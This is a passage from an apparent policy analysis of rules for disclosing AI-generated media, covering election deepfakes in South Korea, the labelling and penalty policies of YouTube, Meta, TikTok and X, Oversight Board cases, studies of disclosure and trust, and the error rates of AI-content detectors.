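The commission has also handled the great majority of cases through removal. It acted against about 390 deepfake posts around the general election of April 2024 and about 10,500 around the presidential election of June 2025, while criminal cases remained rare. This was about a 27-fold increase, but the number of deepfakes in circulation may not have grown as fast. Video generators had improved a great deal by 2025, presidential races attract more attention, and the commission may have searched harder. The 2025 election was also a snap vote after the removal of President Yoon Suk Yeol, so the whole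 official campaign fell inside the 90-day ban. Any realistic AI video made to win votes was therefore unlawful from the start of the campaign, even if it was clearly labelled as AI-generated.

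## Platform rules: labels without fault, penalties for repeated non-disclosure

YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X also usually respond to unlabelled AI content by acting on the post, and they rarely investigate what the poster knew. All four can add a label without finding anyone at fault. They differ more in their penalties. YouTube and Meta take away income or accounts only when people repeatedly fail to disclose. TikTok can remove an unlabelled video the first time, and X suspends some creators' income after a single undisclosed AI video of a war.

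These rules are part of the contract users accept when they open an account, so a platform can enforce them without going to court. A user who disagrees usually starts with the company's own appeal process.

### Who has to disclose

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose "when they use AI to meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". They do this by answering a yes-or-no question about AI use when they upload a video. Its examples include a realistic tornado heading for a real city, so the stranger who made the flood clip would have to answer "Yes". Beauty filters, colour adjustments and unrealistic animation need no disclosure.

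The duty of someone who downloads the clip and uploads it again is less clear. That person did not "use AI", so under the sentence above they have nothing to disclose, much like a sharer in the EU. But on the same page the platform also tells creators to disclose realistic content that "is generated or meaningfully altered with AI", whoever generated it. The question on the upload form is also about the content, which makes this broader reading more likely. Under either reading, a sharer who didn't know the clip was AI-generated would answer "No" on the form.

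Meta's rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads is broader. It requires people to disclose whenever they post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio "that was digitally created or altered". The duty falls on whoever posts the content, even if someone else made it, and the rule doesn't mention knowledge. Someone who uploads the flood clip to Facebook sincerely believing it is real has therefore broken the rule. The duty also covers realistic edits made without AI.

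Meta does not require disclosure for still images, however, and gives the example of a picture of a person riding a bull. A realistic AI photograph of the flooded street would need no disclosure, but a video of it would.

TikTok requires creators to label content in which AI or editing tools realistically depict people or scenes, according to *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms. The previous guidelines (TikTok, 2024) let people use their own caption, watermark or sticker instead of the official label. TikTok also bans AI-generated content that misleads people on matters of public importance. Platforms often call anyone who uploads a video a "creator", so the labeling requirement may also cover a person who uploads someone else's clip.

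X imposes no general disclosure duty, but its *Authenticity* policy (2025) bans sharing fabricated media "as authentic" if it could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. The ban could cover the unknowing sharer of the flood clip, because they present it as authentic and it could send emergency services to the wrong street.

The two versions of X's rule differ on whether the sharer has to be dishonest. The short version, in the general X rules, bans users from "deceptively" sharing harmful synthetic media, which suggests that the sharer must be dishonest. In the longer policy, "deceptively" describes how somebody altered the media, and intent to deceive appears only as one of several alternatives in a clause about genuine media taken out of context. X allows people to share manipulated media in "non-deceptive ways", but it doesn't explain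 whether an honest mistake counts. X may also take no action when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading.

These questions mainly concern people who upload a file as a new post. Someone who presses a share button normally passes on the original post, along with any label it has.

### The labels that platforms add themselves

YouTube may label a video if its creator used YouTube's own AI tools, if the file contains C2PA metadata, or if YouTube's software detects AI. C2PA is an industry standard for signed records, also called Content Credentials, of how a file was made and edited. Since May 2026 the label has appeared on top of short videos and directly below the player for longer ones, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026).

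YouTube states that the label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or its ability to earn money. The label may still reduce the video's audience. PPC Land's *YouTube shifts generative AI labels to spots viewers will actually see* (2026) points out that YouTube recommends videos partly based on what people choose to watch, so a labelled video will be recommended less if viewers skip it.

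A creator who thinks YouTube's software has made a mistake can usually remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use, but not if the label came from C2PA metadata, YouTube's own tools or a manual review. This gives someone with genuine flood footage a quick remedy, but the person who uploaded the fake clip can also use it, in good faith, to remove a correct label. In effect, YouTube accepts the loss of some accurate labels so that creators don't have to argue over wrong ones.

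The notice also gives that person a particular reason to doubt the clip, which they didn't have before. Someone who dismisses the notice without looking at the clip again has at least been careless.

Meta requires users to label AI-generated videos, which it mostly can't detect automatically, but not the images that it can detect. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, explains that Meta can automatically detect AI content made outside Meta only in still images, by reading their metadata. For video and audio, the ordinary "AI info" label depends on the user's disclosure or on a referral to Meta's policy staff. Someone who shares the flood clip without knowing that it is AI-generated will not disclose it, and Meta's systems will probably not label it.

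Meta has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for realistic content that is especially likely to mislead the public about something important. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them. Neither label automatically reduces a post's reach, but people who try to reshare the post may see a pop-up warning. The warning is one of the few measures in any regime that could alert people to a fake before they unknowingly share it.

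TikTok reads C2PA metadata to label content from other companies' tools, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). This works only if the file still contains the metadata.

X introduced an optional "Made with AI" label in early 2026 and soon began adding it to some posts itself. In Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026), a web developer tested the automatic labelling with three AI images. X labelled the one from ChatGPT but not those from Google's Gemini or from Grok, the chatbot built into X. Three images are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the Grok result suggests that X was not reliably detecting even images from its own chatbot. X notifies users when it detects AI. They can remove a label they added themselves but not one that X added, even if they insist they used no AI.

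X has a separate label for manipulated media. In November 2025 it applied this label to a faked video that appeared to show an account was based in Israel, according to PiunikaWeb's *X launches manipulated media labels while eyebrows raise* (2025).

### What it takes to lose income or an account

YouTube threatens penalties only against creators who "consistently choose not to disclose". It may label their videos manually, remove content or suspend them from the programme that pays them. PPC Land reads this as requiring a pattern of behaviour, not one omission. The natural reading is that the penalty also requires knowledge, because creators can't "choose" not to disclose something they don't know. A creator who loses access to the programme can appeal.

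In its public rule, Meta warns only that it "may apply penalties". The company told the Oversight Board that it does so only after repeated failures to disclose, in cases referred to its specialist staff. It can then limit the distribution of a person's posts or temporarily suspend some account features. In China, Rednote threatens suspensions and bans for repeated or severe violations.

Repetition does not prove knowledge, though. Suppose a volunteer who runs a local weather page uploads ten clips a day from other people, and five of them in a month turn out to be AI-made. The volunteer has failed repeatedly by Meta's standard without knowing that any clip was AI-made, but has not chosen to hide anything by YouTube's. The two standards differ less if the platform labelled the first two clips and told the volunteer, who then carried on as before. A penalty for the next three would then be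 closer to one for negligence.

TikTok can be harsher on a first violation. When it introduced its labelling duty in 2023, it told users on the upload screen that a label would "help prevent content removal", as Tubefilter (2023) reported. A person could therefore lose an unlabelled video for a first violation. TikTok reserves bans for people who break its rules repeatedly or severely. Its California report lists warnings and temporary limits on features as other possible sanctions, and the same list applies to every kind of violation.

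A label does not protect a video that breaks another rule. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* explains that the platform bans misinformation and impersonation whether or not someone used AI.

Under X's authenticity policy, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and the user's record. For an isolated or first offence, X may require the user to delete the post or temporarily lock the account. It can also keep a post out of search results and recommendations. X permanently suspends accounts for severe violations, even on a first offence, and users can appeal.

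YouTube therefore closely fits a two-step design, with labels for everyone and penalties only for repeated or knowing failure to disclose. Meta's practice is similar, although its published rule allows penalties for a first mistake. TikTok follows the design for accounts but not for individual videos. X departs from it, most clearly in its rule on war footage.

### X's rule on war footage

X suspends users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made them. A second violation removes them from revenue sharing permanently. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the rule on 3 March 2026, during a war between the United States, Israel and Iran. It was the first time X had required anyone to disclose AI content, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026).

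The rule applies only to people in X's revenue-sharing programme. X finds violations through metadata from AI tools or through Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) emphasises that the accounts can still share such videos, but X will not pay them.

Bier's wording has no exception for honest mistakes. A paid creator who finds a video of a missile strike on another app, believes it is real and posts it can lose three months of income if a Community Note later identifies it as AI-made. X has adopted strict liability with a financial penalty for this small group.

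A reasonable argument for treating paid creators more strictly is that they earn money from views, and fake war videos attract many views. A suspension takes away some of that profit while leaving the creator free to speak, just as strict liability makes a taxi company pay for its accidents. But the comparison with businesses works less well for footage from strangers, because the creator has no contract with whoever filmed it and often cannot contact them.

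The penalty depends on the creator's earnings, not the harm caused. A creator who makes $50 a month from X loses about $150, and one who makes $5,000 loses about $15,000, even if the second creator's video reached fewer people.

As under other strict rules, a worried creator can label everything to be safe, but a "Made with AI" label on real footage of a bombed hospital would help anyone who wants to deny the bombing. During the protests in Iran and the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, the Oversight Board observed people claiming that authentic content was fabricated and that fabricated content was authentic. X's rule contains no penalty for a false AI label.

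### The flood clip on each platform

The war rule doesn't cover a flood, and the person in the test case earns nothing from the post. The table assumes that they download the clip, upload it as a new post, and have no earlier violations.

| Platform | Has the sharer broken a rule? | Will the platform label the clip? | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Unclear, because the main duty is on creators who "use AI" | Yes, if the metadata survives or the software detects AI | None |
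| Facebook and Instagram | Yes, on the wording of the rule | Probably not, unless policy staff review it | None |
| TikTok | Probably | Yes, if the metadata survives | Possible removal or less reach |
| X | Only if the clip could cause confusion or harm, and perhaps only if the sharer is dishonest | Possibly | Usually none, but X could require deletion |

On TikTok, the sharer might lose viewers for a reason unrelated to AI. TikTok can keep "unoriginal content" out of its main recommendation feed, so a copy of somebody else's flood video may reach fewer people even if the flood was real. TikTok also uses software to find copies of videos that break its rules. If it decided that the flood clip was harmful misinformation, it could remove many people's uploads at once, including those from people who believed the clip was real.

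X's rules would not clearly require the person who posted the San Francisco clip there, without TikTok's AI notice, to add a label.

### "Made with AI" on real photographs

A label with no penalty attached can still do harm if it is wrong or misleading, as Meta learned in 2024. Its Oversight Board had reviewed an altered video of President Biden and recommended that Meta label misleading media instead of removing it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) recounts that the company began labelling a wider range of content that May. It added the label when users disclosed AI use or when its systems found standard AI signals in an image.

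The original label read "Made with AI". Within weeks, photographers complained that Instagram was putting it on their real pictures. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a photograph he had taken of a basketball game. He told TechCrunch that he suspected a change to Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the label, and that he couldn't remove it.

The metadata behind such labels could be accurate, since editing programs can record the use of an AI tool even when a photographer has only removed a speck of dust. Meta's mistake was to turn that record into the label "Made with AI", which most people would understand to mean that a computer had invented the picture. For a documentary photographer, whose work is valuable because it shows real events, that is close to an accusation of fraud.

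A knowledge requirement would not have solved this, because many of the photographers knew what software they had used. They objected to the idea that a small correction made the whole photograph an AI product. New York advertisers have a similar problem when they know that a hand is AI-made but not whether it counts as a performer.

Meta changed the label in two stages. In July 2024 it replaced "Made with AI" with "AI info", which is vaguer and less accusatory, but did not change what triggered the label. In September it moved the notice for images that people had only edited with AI into a menu, while wholly generated images kept a visible label. Its help page still makes this distinction.

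The second change dealt with the photographers' complaint but also hid useful information. Someone who photographs a dry street and uses AI to flood it has edited an image, not generated one. If the software records the image as edited, viewers see the notice only if they open the menu.

Very few people are likely to open a menu to find an AI notice. Meta reported that its AI labels appeared more than 380 billion times on Facebook between 1 and 29 October 2024, and that users clicked on them or took a similar action about 26 million times, or roughly once for every 15,000 appearances. The rate on Instagram was slightly lower. Those labels were already visible, so a notice inside a menu probably reaches even fewer people.

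X's new label has the same wording as the one Meta abandoned. Roboin found posts from users who said X had labelled their images although they had not used AI, and none of them could remove the label. Those complaints don't show how often X mislabels images, since some users may have used an AI editing tool without realising.

### How often the labels appear

When uploaders do not disclose that content is AI-generated, labelling depends on the platform's own detection, which independent audits measure. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30 percent of them.

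Instagram labeled 15 of 105 posts in Indicator's smaller test in March 2026. This is a particularly poor result because still images are the one format in which Meta says it can automatically detect content from other companies' tools. The two rounds used different numbers of posts and may have used a different mix of tools, so they are better evidence that large gaps remain than of how much the platforms have improved.

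In October 2025 the Washington Post tested whether eight platforms preserved the information in C2PA metadata by uploading a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with the metadata intact. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. One video can't show how often each platform fails, but this was an easy case because the file contained the metadata that several of the companies had promised to use.

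The flood clip would be harder for platforms to detect, because its metadata may be gone by the time someone finds it and shares it without knowing it is AI-generated. The audits therefore probably overstate how often platforms would warn that person.

Poor detection also weakens penalties for repeated failure. None of these platforms publishes how many failures lead to a penalty, but suppose one acts after detecting three. Indicator found in 2026 that YouTube labelled about half the posts. At that rate, a person would upload six unlabelled AI videos on average before facing a penalty. At TikTok's rate of about a third, it would be nine. Someone who deliberately uses tools that leave no metadata could go on much longer, while someone who unknowingly shares AI files copied straight from popular generators would reach the limit sooner.

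### The Haifa video

The Oversight Board's decision of 10 March 2026 gives the fullest account of how unlabelled AI content gets through Meta's system. It concerned a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that presented itself as a news source. On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, the page posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, with text claiming it was live from Haifa, Israel. The video got more than 700,000 views.

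There were plenty of warnings. Several commenters wrote that the video was AI-made, and unrealistic white birds flew through the picture. Six users reported it a total of nine times. Agence France-Presse, a news agency that also does fact-checking, had already identified a nearly identical TikTok video as AI-generated. Meta's software sent the post to outside fact-checkers, but they had more posts than they could review and never got to it. No Meta employee looked at it until a user appealed to the Board and the Board took the case.

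Meta then defended its decision not to label the video and argued that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label. It did not think Meta had to remove the post, since the video was unlikely to lead to violence and a label was much less intrusive than removal. The Board did not have to decide whether the person who posted the video knew it was fake, because Meta's criteria for the label concern only the content and its likely effect on the public.

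After the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta disabled three administrators' accounts for reasons such as misrepresenting their identity and artificially boosting engagement. The page eventually disappeared because of this, not because of the missing label. The administrators' conduct was a more suitable basis for a severe penalty because Meta could judge it from evidence, without guessing what they believed about one video.

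The decision also shows why relying on users to disclose AI content fails in the most serious cases. The Board noted that a page already posing as a news outlet would not have revealed its own deception. People who share such content honestly can't disclose it either, because they don't know there is anything to disclose. Disclosure then depends on the platform's own detection, which barely existed for most video on Meta's apps.

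Some members of the Board wanted Meta to reduce the reach of such posts as well as label them. The case for reducing reach is strong in wartime, when a fake can spread for hours before anyone sees a correction. But mistakenly reducing a post's reach harms an unknowing sharer more than mislabeling it does, and the sharer is less likely to notice.

Two of the Board's 2025 decisions had already exposed parts of the problem. One, about an alleged recording of a plan to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, showed that Meta's automatic labels worked only on still images. In the other, about protest footage with added chants supporting former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, the Board asked Meta to publish a full description of its three labels, when it applies them and what happens when it does. The Board repeated the request in the Haifa case because the only detailed public account was still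 in its own decisions.

### Meta's reply and the missing figures

The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its wider recommendations are not. The Board asked Meta to explain exactly what happens to people who fail to disclose AI content, including which account features they lose and for how long. It also asked for a separate set of rules on AI content, better detection and far more frequent use of the "High Risk" labels.

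In its reply of 8 May 2026, Meta declined to write separate rules and was still assessing whether it could publish the penalties, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (Mansour, 2026). Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, warned that a few earlier recommendations had remained under assessment for more than two years. Until Meta publishes its criteria, a user who receives a penalty cannot check whether the company waited for repeated failures, or whether it considered that the user might not have known.

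Company reports don't include the data needed to answer these questions. Meta reported that users saw AI labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram in those 29 days of October 2024. It did not report how many of the labels were wrong, how many AI posts it missed or how many people it penalised. If even one in a thousand labels were wrong, more than 360,000 pieces of content on Facebook would have carried a false label in less than a month.

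TikTok's report to California's attorney general for the second half of 2025 describes how users can appeal when TikTok removes a video or keeps it out of the recommendation feed. The report omits the breakdown by content category that the state's transparency law originally required. Courts found those requirements unconstitutional after X challenged the law, so California cannot use it to make platforms reveal how they deal with particular kinds of content.

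## Whether people disclose: incentives and measured compliance

Platforms' software misses so much AI content that disclosure rules still depend heavily on the people who made it. A knowledge requirement doesn't excuse these people, because they know where the content came from. But the stranger who made the flood clip has a reason not to label it, because people watch it thinking a street is really under water, and a label would remove most of its appeal. People who aren't trying to fool anyone also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI.

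### What admitting AI use costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every experiment, participants had less trust in people and firms that disclosed using AI. Disclosure reduced trust by 16 percent for a professor who used AI for grading, 18 percent for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20 percent for graphic designers (Ober, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 2025). Gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the loss of trust.

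Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. People who use AI therefore keep more trust by admitting it than by getting caught, but they keep the most if nobody finds out.

Schilke and Reimann found the same stigma when disclosure was mandatory, although a legal duty might be expected to reduce it, since a label that everyone must use implies less about the person using it. They describe this result in *I Use AI at Work*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE. Participants who often used AI were no more forgiving, but those who liked technology or thought AI was accurate penalised disclosure less.

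In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to three impressions: that the person is not working in the normal way, is less committed to the job, and is less authentic. They warn that this loss can encourage concealment and penalise people who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good.

The penalty looks smaller for creative writing. *The authenticity penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated writing 6.2 percent lower on average when they believed AI was involved. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.24). If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of writing presented as human would be higher than one of writing presented as AI-made about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no penalty.

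*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers, found that trust fell only when the notice described the AI use in detail, though a one-line notice did lead readers to check sources more often. The finding on trust is encouraging for disclosure duties, most of which require only a short label.

None of these experiments tested people reposting a stranger's video. Someone who reposts the flood clip isn't presenting it as their own work, so a label wouldn't much affect how others judge their effort or skill. If they later learn that the clip is AI-generated, the main drawback of adding a label is the embarrassment of having been fooled.

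### Views, likes and silence

A creator who earns money from views may care more about reach than trust, and the evidence on how labels affect reach is mixed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement fell for labelled content, and notes that this could discourage disclosure. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites other studies in which labels barely changed how people engaged with posts or said they would engage. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. But creators choose what to label, so the labelled videos may have differed in other ways.

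*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) examined nearly a million LinkedIn posts and found that people's AI-assisted posts got more engagement than their other posts, partly because they asked readers for engagement more often. The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the difference. Still, a creator who notices the pattern has a reason to use AI and no obvious reason to disclose it.

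### A model of the decision to disclose

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, mathematically model the choice to disclose AI use. A platform decides whether to require disclosure and how heavily to penalise concealment. Each creator then makes one item, with or without AI. If the platform requires disclosure, creators who used AI decide whether to admit it.

Work made without AI has a quality of 1 and costs *c* to make. AI work has quality *v* and costs *δc*, with *δ* < 1. Revenue rises with an item's engagement, and the platform keeps a share *r* of it. Viewers value labelled AI work at a fraction *f* of its quality, and *f* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across creators. The platform detects concealed AI use with probability *β*. If it does, the creator pays a penalty *p*, and viewers discount the work by a further factor *k* because of the concealment.

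| Creator's choice | Expected payoff under a disclosure rule |
|---|---|
| Work without AI | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* |
| Use AI and conceal it | (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* |

Suppose AI work is as good as human work (*v* = 1), but this creator's viewers value it half as much when it is labeled (*f* = 0.5). The platform catches 60 percent of concealment, and exposure removes a fifth of the remaining value (*k* = 0.8). Before the platform takes its share, disclosure is worth 0.5. Concealment without a penalty is worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.64, so the creator doesn't disclose. Disclosure becomes the better choice only if the penalty for being caught exceeds about 0.23.

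Some creators use AI because it is cheap, even though their viewers like the result less. The platform then loses revenue, because it earns commission on engagement and gains nothing from creators' savings on production. A disclosure rule reduces engagement with these creators' AI work, which pushes some of them back to working without AI. But the rule also puts labels on good AI work, which then gets less engagement.

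The central result is that the platform profits from a disclosure rule only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both moderate. The condition is easiest to see when the penalty is high enough to stop all concealment and some creators would work without AI even if there were no rule. Let *s* = *c*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *r*), which is the saving from AI relative to the creator's share of the revenue. Disclosure is then more profitable if

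1 − *s* < *v* < 1 + *s*.

The quality gap between AI and human work must be smaller than the saving. Below the lower limit, nobody uses AI, so the rule makes no difference. Above the upper limit, the platform loses more from labelling good AI work than it gains from discouraging weak AI work.

If AI is so cheap that every creator would use it without a rule, the condition becomes (1 − *β*)*v*² + *s*² < 1. Large savings then count against requiring disclosure, because most creators keep using AI despite the label and the rule mainly lowers their engagement.

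The table applies both conditions to AI work that is 20 percent better than human work, using the values from Wu and colleagues' illustrations (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8). Engagement is the average per creator.

| Production cost saved by AI | Engagement without the rule | Engagement with the rule | Creators using AI, without and with the rule | More profitable for the platform |
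|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.014 | 1.008 | 48%, 29% | No rule |
| 80% | 0.840 | 0.881 | 100%, 64% | Disclosure rule |
| 95% | 0.840 | 0.825 | 100%, 73% | No rule |

If AI work is exactly as good as human work and the other values stay the same, the rule is more profitable no matter how much AI saves, so the summary that both must be moderate is slightly oversimplified.

"Optimal" here means most profitable for the platform. The model leaves out the harm to people who believe a fake flood is real, so it can't settle whether a law should require disclosure. Wu and colleagues also find that disclosure always reduces creators' total profit, even when the platform gains.

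The result depends most on the assumption that viewers value labelled work less. If they didn't, a label would not disadvantage creators, and honest ones would not mind adding it. Viewers in the model also trust that unlabelled work is human-made, although they might reasonably suspect that some of it is AI-generated. And creators whose human work the platform wrongly flags can correct the mistake without effort or expense, which makes enforcement look less burdensome than it was for Tang, who had to sue.

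Everyone in the model also knows whether they used AI, so the model leaves out people who share AI-generated content without knowing it. Those people can respond to a higher penalty only by checking more, posting less or labelling everything.

### Journals that require disclosure

Academic publishing is a good test of self-reporting because authors normally know whether they used AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 journals and found that about 70 percent had an AI policy, nearly always one requiring disclosure. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 (about 0.1 percent) that disclosed using AI for writing.

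The disclosure rate rose to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. By then, He and Bu estimated that one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it. Their method estimates AI use across groups of papers and can mistake formulaic technical prose for AI text. It also can't distinguish light language polishing from wholesale generation, and some journals may not require authors to report polishing.

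The policies themselves seem to have made little difference. AI use grew at similar rates in journals with and without them. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with policies, but so were about 70 percent of the journals, so this is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect. (The comparison is crude, because journals publish different numbers of papers and some policies were very new.)

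Astronomy has a similar gap between AI use and disclosure. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "underscore", in 207,111 papers. They estimated that 54 percent of papers from 2025 showed traces of AI assistance, while only 0.81 percent of all papers that year disclosed it, or about one disclosure for every 66 papers with traces. The estimate depends on how common those words would have become without AI, but even their lowest estimate, 36 percent, implies only about one disclosure for every 44 such papers.

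He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules, may be unsure which uses count, or may fear that editors and reviewers will think less of them. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasised the last reason, which fits the trust experiments. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected the description of silence as a "cautious approach" and said, "I would describe it as a lie." He also wanted publishers to drop vague exceptions such as "light editing".

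An actual-knowledge standard would cover almost all of these authors, even those unaware of the journal's policy, because they knew they had used AI. A lenient fault standard therefore can't explain the low rate of disclosure. Stricter liability would probably change little while journals rarely check and authors expect disclosure to count against them.

### Mathematicians began to disclose

Disclosure has grown much faster in mathematics. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. It was about half by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

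For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 papers submitted to two areas of mathematics in one week of September. Fifty-three reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and eight for other tasks such as language editing. Six stated that the authors had used no AI, and the other 85 had no statement about AI use.

These figures don't measure compliance, because nobody knows how many of the authors who disclosed nothing had used AI. Mathematicians were also using AI much more by the autumn, so disclosure could have risen even if users were no more willing to disclose it. But the contrast with astronomy is large, and a change in norms is plausibly part of the explanation. Once well-known results openly credit AI, disclosing its use looks less like admitting laziness. Biology may be changing too, since Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized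 AI tools* found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge language models.

De Bie also emailed the 152 papers' authors to ask for a statement. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add one when they revised their paper. A polite request with no penalty therefore persuaded at least some people, although nobody has checked how many kept their promise.

De Bie wants authors who used no AI to say so as well. That would make a missing statement noticeable and turn a knowing omission into a false statement, which is harder to excuse as an oversight. The yes-or-no questions on YouTube and in India's sample form work in a similar way.

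### Influencers who know they are being paid

Influencer advertising is an older case for comparison. Influencers know when a company has paid them, and EU consumer law already requires them to make advertising recognisable. In 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities published a check of 576 influencers. Of these, 97 percent posted commercial content, but only 20 percent systematically disclosed it as advertising. Thirty-eight percent did not use the platforms' disclosure labels.

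The 20 percent figure counts only influencers who disclosed consistently, so it doesn't mean that 80 percent of advertisements were unlabelled. It is still low for a duty that people can fulfil by switching on a label. The influencers' incentives resemble those of the stranger who made the flood clip, because a recommendation is more persuasive when it looks like a friend's advice.

TikTok creators did somewhat better with AI labels. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that 58 percent of AI content in its first sample and 41 percent in its second had no label. Creators had added all but one of the labels themselves, so disclosure in these samples depended almost entirely on self-reporting.

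### Evidence of chilling

No published study appears to compare how people behave under strict liability and under a knowledge requirement for AI disclosure. The claims that strict liability would discourage people from sharing genuine content and make them check content more carefully therefore rest on economic theory, court reasoning and experience with other kinds of speech.

The closest experiments are two in Rhein-Main-Universitäten's *When Transparency Changes Creativity*, in which participants created images with an AI generator. Some expected the people judging their work to learn that they had used AI. Those who expected a lay audience to be told wrote prompts with 31.9 percent fewer words and reported 13.9 percent less effort. They worried that the audience would not recognise their own contribution. When participants expected expert judges to be told, the effects were small and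 not statistically significant.

This is a kind of chilling effect, although people still created images and only put less effort into them. Viewers found the resulting images more novel but less attractive. The study tested the effect of expecting a label rather than fearing a penalty, so the same drop in effort could occur under any fault standard, even if nobody could be fined.

The model also predicts that some creators stop using AI. In its example with an 80 percent cost saving, 36 percent of creators go back to working without it. We don't know whether real creators do this. Some Chinese artists have changed their behaviour by livestreaming their drawing to avoid suspicion, but complaints and anecdotes can't show how many others post less.

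Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give people a mock feed of real and AI-made clips and a small payment for each clip they share. They would tell one group that they will lose money for sharing any unlabelled AI clip, and another that they will lose money only if they knew it was AI-made. A third group could face a penalty only after ignoring a notice. The main measures would be how many real and fake clips each group shared, and how often people labelled real clips as AI-made. Small payments would not reproduce the fear of a lawsuit, but they would test the incentives that both sides of the argument rely on.

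### When too many things have labels

The easiest way for posters to avoid liability under a strict rule is to label any clip they are unsure about, but this makes labels less informative. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clips in a feed are AI-made, and people label 80 of them. If nobody labels a real clip, every labelled clip is AI-made. If nervous posters also label 300 of the 900 real clips, only 80 of the 380 labelled clips, or 21 percent, are AI-made. Viewers who learn this will sensibly start to ignore the label, and it will no longer warn them about the flood clip.

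Nobody has measured well how often people label real content as AI-generated to be safe, either. Some New York advertisers planned to label doubtful cases, such as AI-made hands, but these did contain AI content. In publishing and influencer advertising, far too few people disclose. Over-labelling seems most likely where penalties are large and enforcement is visible, which was not the case in either field.

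Too few labels cause a different problem, because people may assume that anything without a label is real. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites research in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. It also cites research in which labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI content. However, Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of labels on news in which unlabelled misinformation gained no extra credibility.

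If the effect is real, partial compliance could lead more people to share AI-generated content unknowingly. In a feed where many AI videos have labels, the unlabelled flood clip would look more trustworthy than it would in a feed with no labels. A court applying a negligence standard would then have to decide whether relying on the missing label was reasonable, even though creators often leave labels off.

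## Detection errors and the cost of enforcement at scale

Under strict liability, an enforcer has to prove only that a clip is AI-made and had no label. Software can estimate whether the clip is AI-made and check for a label in seconds, so a platform can automate the whole process. A knowledge-based duty also requires evidence of what the person knew when they posted, and the video file doesn't contain that.

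When enforcement is automated, users bear the consequences of the software's mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags footage of a real flood as AI-generated, strict liability penalises the person who filmed it unless they can show that the detector is wrong.

### A good detector and 130 million videos

People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to OCPL. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the AI-made ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The two shares of AI-made videos in the table are also assumptions.

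| Per day | If 10% of uploads are AI-made | If 1% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos caught | 11.7 million | 1.17 million |
| AI-made videos missed | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Other videos wrongly flagged | 1.17 million | 1.29 million |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but its flags are less reliable in the second because fewer of the videos are AI-made and more are real. If *s* is the share of uploaded videos that are AI-made, *c* the share of AI-made videos that the detector catches, and *w* the share of real videos that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *sc* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*w*).

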